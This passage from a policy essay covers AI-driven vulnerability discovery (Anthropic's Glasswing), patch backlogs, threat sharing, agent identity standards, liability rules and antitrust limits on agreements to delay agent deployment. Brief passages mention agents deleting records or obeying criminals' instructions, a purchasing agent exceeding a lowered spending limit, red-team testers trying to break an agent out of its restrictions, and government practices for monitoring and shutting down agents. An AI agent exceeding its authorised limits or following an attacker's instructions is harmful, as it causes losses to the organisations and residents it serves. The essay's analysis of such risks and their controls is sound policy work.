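Repairing someone else's software takes longer. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report to the maintainers. The maintainers then design and release a patch, which users still have to install. The November figures in the table come from *Glasswing* (2026), in which the German technology site KIberblick compares Anthropic's numbers with a critic's.

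| Stage of the open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Real, among those reviewed | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

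Human checking is the first bottleneck. By November reviewers had checked only about 17% of the possible flaws, so the 94.2% rate of real findings may not hold for the rest. Anthropic (2026) also counts a finding as real if it duplicates another or if the maintainers decline to fix it. The model's severity ratings are less reliable. In May, reviewers agreed that only 62% of the flaws it rated high or critical were that serious.

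Maintainers' time is the next bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of roughly 530 serious flaws but only 22 of the other 1,066 or so, which suggests that they were fixing the worst flaws first. Anthropic puts the average repair time for serious flaws at two weeks, but that average leaves out flaws still waiting to be fixed, so it understates how long a typical repair will take.

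The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, partly because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November total. A flaw counts as patched if a patch appeared after the report, so the maintainers might have found some of these flaws themselves. Other patches may have gone uncounted because nobody announced them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much bleaker. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public record marks as fixed, and KIberblick points out that they are part of the 629 patches. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer. But if an attacker can find an unreported flaw, it is no safer than a reported flaw that hasn't been fixed, so the low percentage does describe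 how much work remains.

VulnCheck also argues that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. It cites a jump in duplicates, from two in September to over 1,600 in November. But Anthropic defines duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so the jump isn't evidence that anyone else found the flaws.

Few of the flaws are known to have led to attacks. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with discovering 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knew of attacks using two of them. Across all AI-discovered flaws, it found that 14 of 1,061 had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The low rate may mean that nobody would have used most of these flaws, in which case repairing them spared no losses for a hospital that is waiting to deploy its own agents. It may also mean that repairs came in time, so the counts can't show how much loss the project has prevented.

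The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders have to take too much on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company wouldn't release details. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until users have updated. It does publish a commitment hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the full report. Once the report is released, anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves what the company wrote and roughly when, but not that the flaw was serious.

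OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that curl joined in October, sends its findings to maintainers without human checking, so the maintainers have to check them. Security testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and found only one invalid, though 11 repeated known issues or other findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). That is encouraging, but most of the reports the scanner sent to curl turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

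### Patches that arrive faster than anyone installs them

A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and it can expose the others because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance cites an estimate that the median time from publication of a flaw to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to less than ten hours. Most organisations take longer than that to patch. Alger (2026), in *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*, reports a survey of over 900 security practitioners in which 9% of organisations patched critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours and another 74% took between one and seven days.

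Many flaws stay open much longer. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% to 97% of the open serious flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. These figures make firms look slower to fix flaws than they are, because flaws that nobody fixes pile up. A firm that found 100 new flaws a month, fixed 95 at once and never fixed the other five would have 180 open flaws after three years, 92% of them over three months old.

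Organisations often have reasons to delay patching. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) describes a survey of 1,300 security leaders by Chainguard, a security vendor. Large companies most often blamed disruption to their operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while 59% of smaller ones had trouble testing patches. Medical devices and industrial control systems can go months or years between updates because a change may need a regulator's approval or interrupt a service.

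Faster discovery can therefore add to the pressure to deploy an agent. One of the first releases from Palo Alto Networks after it joined Glasswing contained over five times as many patches as usual. If a council can test and install 20 patches a month and its suppliers start sending 100, it will be 480 behind after six months. In the earlier example, a council whose agent would halve its losses should deploy early if it loses more than about £66,700 a month. If it now loses £60,000 a month, it should wait. But if the uninstalled patches raise its losses to £75,000, then by the same rule it should deploy the agent early, even though it still can't control it.

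Publishing a patch may alert attackers to a flaw, but this adds little danger if their AI could have found the flaw unaided. In that case, leaving it unrepaired does little to protect users. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similarly capable models within six to twelve months, which strengthens the case for publishing patches quickly.

The council has other ways to catch up. Suppliers can install updates themselves, as they already do for much software that customers use over the internet. The council can also start by fixing the flaws that attackers are known to be using, which would be about one in a hundred. Anthropic recommends two-factor login, safer default settings and thorough logs because they help even when a patch is late.

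### Who gets access

Glasswing's partners are organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of those joining in June could affect over 100 million people. A council or a small accountancy firm would not qualify as a partner, but it gains when a partner repairs software it uses. A council gets no such help with a benefits system that its own staff wrote fifteen years ago.

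In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access. Todd reports that the lowest is open to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, and to open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. Applicants must describe their security work and confirm that they have certain controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. They must also let Anthropic keep data to watch for misuse, at least until it offers an alternative, and a hospital with patient records may not want to agree to that. A hospital with no security staff could also qualify but have nobody to use the model.

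Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the scanner as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That rule is reasonable, since more reports would only add to the backlog of an overloaded volunteer, but it means the scanner gives the least help to the projects that are slowest to fix flaws.

An organisation with access to a model may also still be running an agent if it uses the model to hunt for flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an alternative in which security products run the model in the background and customers receive only a result, such as an alert or a suggested patch. In Claude Security, a person must approve every patch. A hospital that buys such a product gets some of the benefit without giving an agent control of its systems, though it still needs a way to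 undo a bad patch.

### Pooled threat data

Organisations also share signs of attack, such as attackers' internet addresses and the wording of phishing emails. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects these signs from members and sends out warnings. Bono's model formally supports linking such signals. But reporting an attack uses staff time and may embarrass the victim, which adds to Bono's reasons for expecting organisations to share too little.

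*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing lets firms reach the same level of security for less money. In the model, without some reward for contributing, each firm tries to rely on the others' spending. The record of the US government's automated exchange fits this model. The news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, although well over a hundred had signed up to receive data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the volume shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after an important federal agency stopped contributing.

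*Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) measured what a coalition of over 4,000 volunteers added by pooling web addresses that criminals were using during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of what the coalition published came from existing industry sources, and existing detection services had already flagged 58% of the addresses on its blocklist. They had flagged only 25% of the addresses related to Covid-19, so the volunteers did add something on their chosen topic. But those addresses made up less than 4% of the list, partly because an automated quality check rejected many of the volunteers' own submissions.

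The study measures new information, not prevented losses. A better test would randomly delay a warning to some members and compare how often the attack hit them with how often it hit members warned immediately, but the delay would be hard to justify. A lottery for places in an oversubscribed centre, like the one for a shared filter, would avoid that problem.

American law removes some of the reasons companies have for not sharing threat data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks and share threat data for security purposes, and it protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. Competitors can exchange such data without breaking antitrust law, and what companies give the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.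 The Act doesn't require anyone to share, so it does little about free-riding.

Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November in a stopgap spending law, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, anything companies have shared after that date lacks the Act's protections, though earlier sharing keeps them. Comparing how much companies shared before and during the 2025 lapse would help show how much the law matters.

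Shared defences can also lose their funding. The shared defence centre for American state and local governments lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began to charge for membership. Small towns, which have the fewest staff to spot attacks themselves, are among the most likely to drop out.

### A shared defence that installs itself

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened in late 2015, solved an installation problem much like the one that holds up patches. Websites need a certificate to encrypt their traffic, which stops others on the same network from reading a visitor's password. Owners used to have to buy a certificate, prove that they controlled the site, install the certificate by hand and remember to renew it, so many small sites went without one.

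With Let's Encrypt, a small program on the website's server requests a certificate. The service responds with a test that only someone in control of the site could pass, such as placing a particular file at a particular address. Once the service confirms the result, it issues a free certificate, and the program installs it. Certificates have traditionally lasted 90 days, and the program renews them automatically. Aas and colleagues (2019), who built the service, report in *Let's Encrypt* that by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other issuers combined.

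In February 2020 Let's Encrypt reported that 81% of page loads worldwide were encrypted, up from 58% in June 2017. It was protecting 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million. That is less than two cents per site, a cost few organisations could match by protecting themselves on their own.

Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the 23-point rise. Google's search engine had favoured encrypted sites since 2014, and in July 2018 its Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted page "not secure". Other companies also gave away certificates. Page loads understate the service's effect because they mostly go to popular sites, whose owners could always afford a certificate. The number of certificates overstates it, since some owners would have bought one elsewhere. The service probably mattered most for small sites. Some web hosts switched on free certificates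 for all their customers at once, so comparing those customers with similar sites at other hosts would give a better estimate.

The program on the server can be fully automatic because its task is narrow and requires no language model or judgement. Software patches are harder to automate because they can break things, so the precedent applies best to routine updates of standard software.

### Depending on a common defence

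A defence that many organisations share can fail them all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, later one of Glasswing's launch partners, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Let's Encrypt had a milder failure in early 2020, when it discovered a bug that affected about 3 million of its 116 million active certificates. Industry rules required it to cancel them within days, but it left over a million in place past the deadline because cancelling them would have broken websites.

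Releasing updates to a few users first limits this kind of damage but leaves the rest exposed for longer. Small organisations may also be worse off writing their own defences, since a council that does so will make mistakes that nobody else is looking for. Glasswing adds a different danger, because Anthropic holds details of more than 4,000 reported flaws with no recorded patch, and many more that it hasn't reported. Anyone who stole those details would have a list of ways into widely used software.

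Another objection is that the defences depend heavily on one company. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards against misuse, an American export-control decision disrupted customers' use of it (Atlantic Council, *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, 2026). A hospital that waits is better protected against such disruption than one that runs the model, because repaired flaws stay repaired even if the supplier withdraws. The hospital would lose that supplier's future repairs, but other suppliers also make some. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

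Slow repair is the hardest of these problems to solve with more AI. Anthropic's August fund for open-source security provides $35 million in credits for its own models. The models can draft patches, but the credits can't be used to pay volunteers to review them. Sending fewer, better-checked reports may help more. KIberblick runs a small AI flaw-finding service that confirms every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. Maintainers might not keep up that rate if they received thousands of findings, even carefully checked ones.

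## Standards, liability rules and agreements to wait

Standards, liability rules and agreements can affect some losses that shared repairs and warnings do not, such as those from large numbers of letters or hard bargaining. A standard can make it cheaper to deploy an agent safely or to refuse other people's agents. A liability rule changes who pays for a loss, and an agreement changes what other organisations do.

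A standard can strengthen the case for either waiting or deploying. In the invented example, the council losing £40,000 a month waited because deploying nine months early would save £180,000, while the expected cost of failure was £300,000. If a standard for agents' permissions cut that cost to £150,000, the council should deploy at once, although it still wouldn't be ready. If a standard instead shortened the preparation from nine months to four, deploying early would save £80,000, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

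### What one organisation can control

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance binds the interacting agents.

| Tier | Example | What one organisation can control alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | An insurer's own claims agents | Permissions, tests of the whole system, and the power to stop agents or undo their actions | Little, apart from the AI supplier |
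| Federated governance: several organisations share rules | Buyers' and suppliers' agents in a marketplace | Its own agent's limits, human approval and filters on outgoing data | Shared identities and logs, joint testing, cooling-off periods |
| Open environments: no common authority | An agent dealing with strangers' agents on the web | Its own agent's tools, spending and choice of whom to deal with | Trusted identities, reputations and a way to halt failures that spread |

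One of the report's examples shows that a company can't provide every safeguard itself. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through a negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have made the agent check again before committing, but only the marketplace can give both sides a cooling-off period.

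An organisation's tier can also change through other parties' decisions alone. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers becomes part of a larger system when a customer sends an agent. A hospital might deploy a booking assistant with controls that suit patients, then find that patients' agents are testing it thousands of times a day and that the controls are no longer adequate. The tiers don't cover organisations with no agents, so the framework can't show what they lose by waiting.

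Reid and colleagues describe two designs for agents in open environments. The first is a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary standards to decide whom to trust. The second is restricted to a narrow task, few tools, set procedures and answers drawn only from approved documents. Testers play a hostile customer, then take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the restrictions. This agent is less flexible than the first, but it can still turn a rambling claim into a completed form.

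A tightly restricted agent may be enough for an organisation whose problem is the volume of requests it receives. A council could let an agent read complaints and find the relevant records, but not pay refunds or close cases. Industry practitioners consulted by Reid and colleagues said that companies mostly keep public-facing agents under tight restrictions. They also said that many broader agents never get past the trial stage, because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. The group was small, but its accounts are some evidence that companies stay cautious despite the pressure to deploy.

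### Recognising other people's agents

An organisation can admit, limit or refuse outside agents without running any of its own, if it can recognise them. Websites have long recognised visitors by their internet address and the name their software sends, but that name can be false, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share its addresses.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a more reliable method, called Web Bot Auth. The agent's provider publishes a public key, a long number used to check signatures, at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then record, limit, allow or block requests linked to that address, even if it has never dealt with the provider before.

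A council using this method could let signed agents submit a structured form, cap the number of requests from each provider, and ask unsigned automated visitors to sign. None of this requires a language model. Most of the cost is for ordinary web software, which a supplier could build once for hundreds of councils.

The signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a resident authorised it. Someone who copies a signed request may be able to reuse it for a while, so Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signing is voluntary, and a blocked provider can start again at a new address. They designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and it offers little protection against attackers.

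It also only partly solves the volume problem, because the web address generally identifies the agent's provider, not its user. If an organisation accepted only 50 complaints a day from a popular provider, it would shut out the fifty-first resident, however reasonable the complaint. Setting a cap for each resident would require a login or an identity check.

Checking for agents' signatures also won't detect chatbot-written letters that residents paste into emails themselves, as in most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Suppose a council receives 1,000 AI-assisted letters a month, 870 sent by residents and 130 by agents. If 100 of the agents' letters are signed, refusing every signed letter would reduce the load by only 10%.

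Refusing all signed agents would also give their operators a reason to stop signing, and Perplexity has already declined to label its assistant for Amazon. Operators need to gain something by identifying their agents, such as a faster route to a decision. One example from payments is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The shop doesn't need an agent of its own to accept the payment.

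Outside such schemes, no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but no organisation has both the authority and the funding to start issuing credentials. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who relies on it. Credentials also need to be traceable to a person or company. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, so limiting each agent there would barely restrain its owner.

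### Whether an organisation may refuse

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think online platforms already have too much freedom to refuse agents. They argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead. Under their proposal, agents would identify themselves and whoever authorised them. Platforms would disclose how they treat agents, and would restrict access only to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means.

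Pattison and colleagues wrote their paper in July 2026, before the appeals court lifted Amazon's order against Perplexity, so American companies now have less legal power to refuse agents than it describes. They can still forbid agents in their terms of service and use technical barriers.

The argument for delegation is especially strong for public services. A disabled resident may need an agent to complete a claim, and can't take the claim to another council. A blanket ban would fail the test that Pattison and colleagues propose, but a cap on repeated submissions could pass it, because the harm is concrete and the restriction mild. If lawmakers adopted their principles, organisations would have to handle more agent traffic, and identifying agents would matter more because it allows narrower limits than a ban.

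### How far the standards have got

Much of the American work takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk that November, still described the project as planned.

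In September, NIST (2026) finished guidance on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to use a service. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Also in October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the agencies' term for AI. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

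These standards are further along for an organisation's own agents than for other people's, so for now they do more to help an organisation run an agent than to help it manage without one. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, established protocols such as OAuth 2.0 can already give a company's agents separate identities and narrow, short-lived permissions. A customer's agent is harder to recognise, because the customer may give it a password, and it then looks like the customer. The industry group FIDO is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, likewise says the systems agents rely on are still maturing.

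NIST also observes that organisations are deploying agents with little regard for good identity practice, for example by giving them permanent passwords. That is evidence of premature deployment, though NIST doesn't count the cases. It attributes the haste to pressure to innovate, become more efficient and show a return on AI spending. An organisation could face those pressures even if no outside agent reached it.

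### When a standard becomes an entry requirement

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is explicitly meant to speed up adoption, so that people adopt agents widely and with confidence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence what buyers require and what supervisors enforce.

A published standard makes it easy for a large buyer to demand that suppliers use agents, because the buyer can cite the standard in one line of a contract. Suppose a hospital group requires each supplier to have an agent that answers the group's purchasing agent within a minute, in a standard format. A small wholesaler that quotes by email would have to deploy an agent or lose the business, even if the group's agent had never outbargained it. If the group specified only the format and response time, the wholesaler could instead use an ordinary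 program that looks up prices.

Contracts can also hold adoption back. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all. Such clauses have become almost routine. A supplier bound by one has a reason to wait, and its rivals may have the same reason because they sell to the same buyers. But a total ban also covers harmless uses, such as an agent that schedules deliveries inside the supplier's own systems and never touches the buyer's data. Lewis Silkin objects to such bans because they slow down useful tools. A clause that required specific controls would stop fewer harmless uses.

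### The American move to chip cards

The American switch to chip cards is a precedent for using liability to speed up the adoption of a technology. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes copying much harder. But the chip helps only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

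Until 1 October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually paid. The card networks then changed who paid in one of the four possible cases.

| | The shop's terminal reads chips | The shop's terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has issued a chip card | Bank pays | Shop pays (before October 2015, the bank paid) |
| The bank has issued only a stripe card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

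Suppose a shop takes $800 of counterfeit payments a year and a chip terminal costs $500. Under the old rule the shop lost nothing to these payments, so it had no reason to buy a terminal to prevent them. Under the new rule it loses $800 a year once the banks have issued chip cards, so it buys one. Banks also gain more from issuing chip cards, because this shifts losses to shops that haven't upgraded. The networks deliberately made one party's adoption increase another's losses from waiting, and outside agents may create the same kind of pressure by accident.

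Shops did upgrade, though mostly after the deadline. According to Visa, the number of American locations accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in March 2019, or about 80% of storefronts. Counterfeit fraud at the shops that had upgraded fell by 87%.

Some of that fraud moved elsewhere. Mastercard reported in 2016 that the cost of counterfeit fraud fell 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished upgrading, but rose 77% at large retailers that had barely begun. Criminals also turned to online shopping, where buyers type in the card number and the chip does not protect against fraud. The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

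The total therefore rose by about $0.4 billion. Chip cards can't explain the whole increase in remote fraud, since online shopping was growing anyway. But online shops usually pay for fraudulent orders, and buying a chip terminal couldn't protect them.

The rule also penalised some shops that had tried to comply. They had bought terminals but couldn't switch them on until the card industry certified them, and in the meantime they had to pay for counterfeit purchases. Small retailers in Florida sued the card networks over this in 2016. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to convert, got a later deadline, which was eventually extended to 2021.

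### Liability for agents

If lawmakers copied the chip-card rule, they would punish caution, because an organisation without a defensive agent would pay for losses that an agent might have prevented. A chip terminal does one narrow job, and the industry tests it before use. But an agent can delete records or follow a criminal's instructions, so a deadline for buying one could cause more harm than it prevents.

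Liability could instead depend on which controls an organisation used. Suppose a criminal's agent imitates a hospital's supplier and asks the hospital to send payments to a new bank account. The law could make the hospital bear the loss only if it failed to phone the supplier on a known number before changing the details. A hospital with no AI could comply, and one with an agent would have to make sure the agent didn't skip the call. Such a rule would reward readiness, but somebody would have to keep the list of required checks up to date as attacks change.

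Liability could also discourage premature deployment directly, without banning it, by making organisations count the losses their agents cause others. Suppose again that the council loses £40,000 a month and that its unready agent has an expected failure cost of £300,000, of which £200,000 would fall on residents. Deploying early would save the council £180,000 and cost it only £100,000, so it would deploy. If it had to compensate residents in full, it would wait. If it were losing £80,000 a month, deploying early would save it £360,000, so it would deploy even with full liability.

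Compensation works this way only if residents can trace the harm and prove who caused it. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a closed workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials, reports that some participants doubted existing law was adequate when several parties shape what an agent does. The group saw value in deciding in advance who is responsible for each part. It expected platforms to restrict agents and insist on identification if they bear the liability, and customers to be slow to adopt agents if they bear it. These are informed predictions rather than findings about what platforms or customers have done.

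Liability rules could also make the operators of outside agents pay for the losses they cause. This would reduce what an organisation loses while it waits to deploy its own agent. A shop could recover the cost of a mistaken bulk order from the company whose agent placed it, if the agent had identified itself. But a criminal abroad wouldn't pay, and charging residents for long complaints would deter some who are owed money from complaining.

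### When an agreement to wait could hold

Rivals might agree to wait if they harm each other by deploying before they are ready. In the invented example of two hospitals in a trap, each loses 100 if both wait and 130 if both deploy, while a hospital that deploys alone loses 80. If these losses are monthly and a hospital that discovers a breach deploys too, then a hospital that breaks the agreement has monthly losses 20 lower than under the agreement until the other hospital notices, and 30 higher afterwards.

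Whether keeping the agreement is worthwhile depends on *p*, the chance each month that neither hospital is ready and the situation continues for another month. If the other hospital discovers a breach after one month, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when *p* is at least 40%. If discovery takes three months, *p* must be at least 74%. An agreement to wait therefore needs a way for each party to see what the others are running, which is difficult when an agent works in a back office.

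A fixed end date weakens the agreement. In the last month, a hospital can gain 20 by deploying and has no later months in which to lose anything. If both hospitals expect this, neither has a reason to wait in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first. Tying the end to readiness works better if neither hospital knows exactly when that will be. It also gives both a reason to prepare, though a hospital might delay its preparations if the agreement protected it from competition.

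Newcomers can also undermine an agreement to wait. Two insurers competing for a contract could both gain by waiting until their agents were cheap and safe to deploy, but a third insurer that hadn't signed the agreement could take the contract. Such agreements are more plausible where there are few competitors, they know one another, and licences protect them from new entrants.

Agreements to wait can't bind attackers, who are hard to identify, already break the law, and gain when their targets stay poorly defended. An agreement not to use defensive agents might even show attackers which organisations are vulnerable. Thousands of applicants or complainants can't negotiate a joint promise either, though the office handling their cases can set rules for all of them.

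### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay a technology may break antitrust law, because their customers lose the benefit of competition. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, according to the Associated Press, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Even public support for restraint can therefore lead to litigation, though the suit doesn't establish that the companies broke the law.

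In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about cooperation on AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Both the lawsuit and the experts' answers concern companies that develop AI, not organisations deciding whether to use it.

A European case about carmakers is closer to the adopters' position. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Insurers that jointly delayed unsafe agents could argue that their restraint protected the public. But their customers might have to wait for lower prices, and a court might ask why each insurer couldn't set its own safety conditions. The 2015 American law that lets competitors share threat data doesn't cover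 a joint promise to delay a technology.

Councils rarely compete for customers, so an agreement among them to wait would raise fewer antitrust concerns. It would also achieve less, because one council's complaints agent doesn't usually send more complaints to other councils. Firms whose rivals are cutting costs have more to gain from agreeing to wait, but they also face more legal risk.

Those firms can seek the same result through a regulator. An insurance supervisor could bar every insurer from letting an agent settle claims until the insurer shows that it can limit, monitor and reverse what the agent does. The rule would cover newcomers, and no insurer would have to trust another's promise. It would reduce the reward for moving first, much as batch auctions would for trading firms. But it could also protect established insurers if only large ones could afford the tests, so the supervisor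 would need to scale the tests to what each agent can do.
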